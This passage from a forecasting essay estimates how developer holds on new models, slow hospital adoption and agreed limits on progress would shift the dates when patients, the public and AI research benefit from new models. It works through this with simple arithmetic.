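Suppose a hospital needs three years to test and adopt a new model. If the developer holds the model for two months before release, the hospital's patients benefit 38 months after C, and removing the hold would shorten that wait by only about 5%. If the developer waits only 14 days before using the model internally, its research could benefit about three years before the patients do.

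Forecasters who think holds will stay short should therefore add weeks or months for them, and add years only where adoption is slow. Those who expect more holds like the one on Mythos have reason to add longer delays for particular abilities, such as finding security flaws, since the public may not get full access to those for a long time. Neither group should add these delays to forecasts of AI's effect on AI research, which does not depend on a public release.

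Agreed limits could justify adding years to all of these dates, since they would slow the development of new models and so make C itself later. If a limit on perplexity cut the speed of progress to Ivanov's 52%, two years' progress would take

2 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 3.8 years

His estimated range, 35% to 75%, gives 2.7 to 5.7 years. These figures depend on every leading developer obeying the limit, and by early December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had not agreed on how to measure it.
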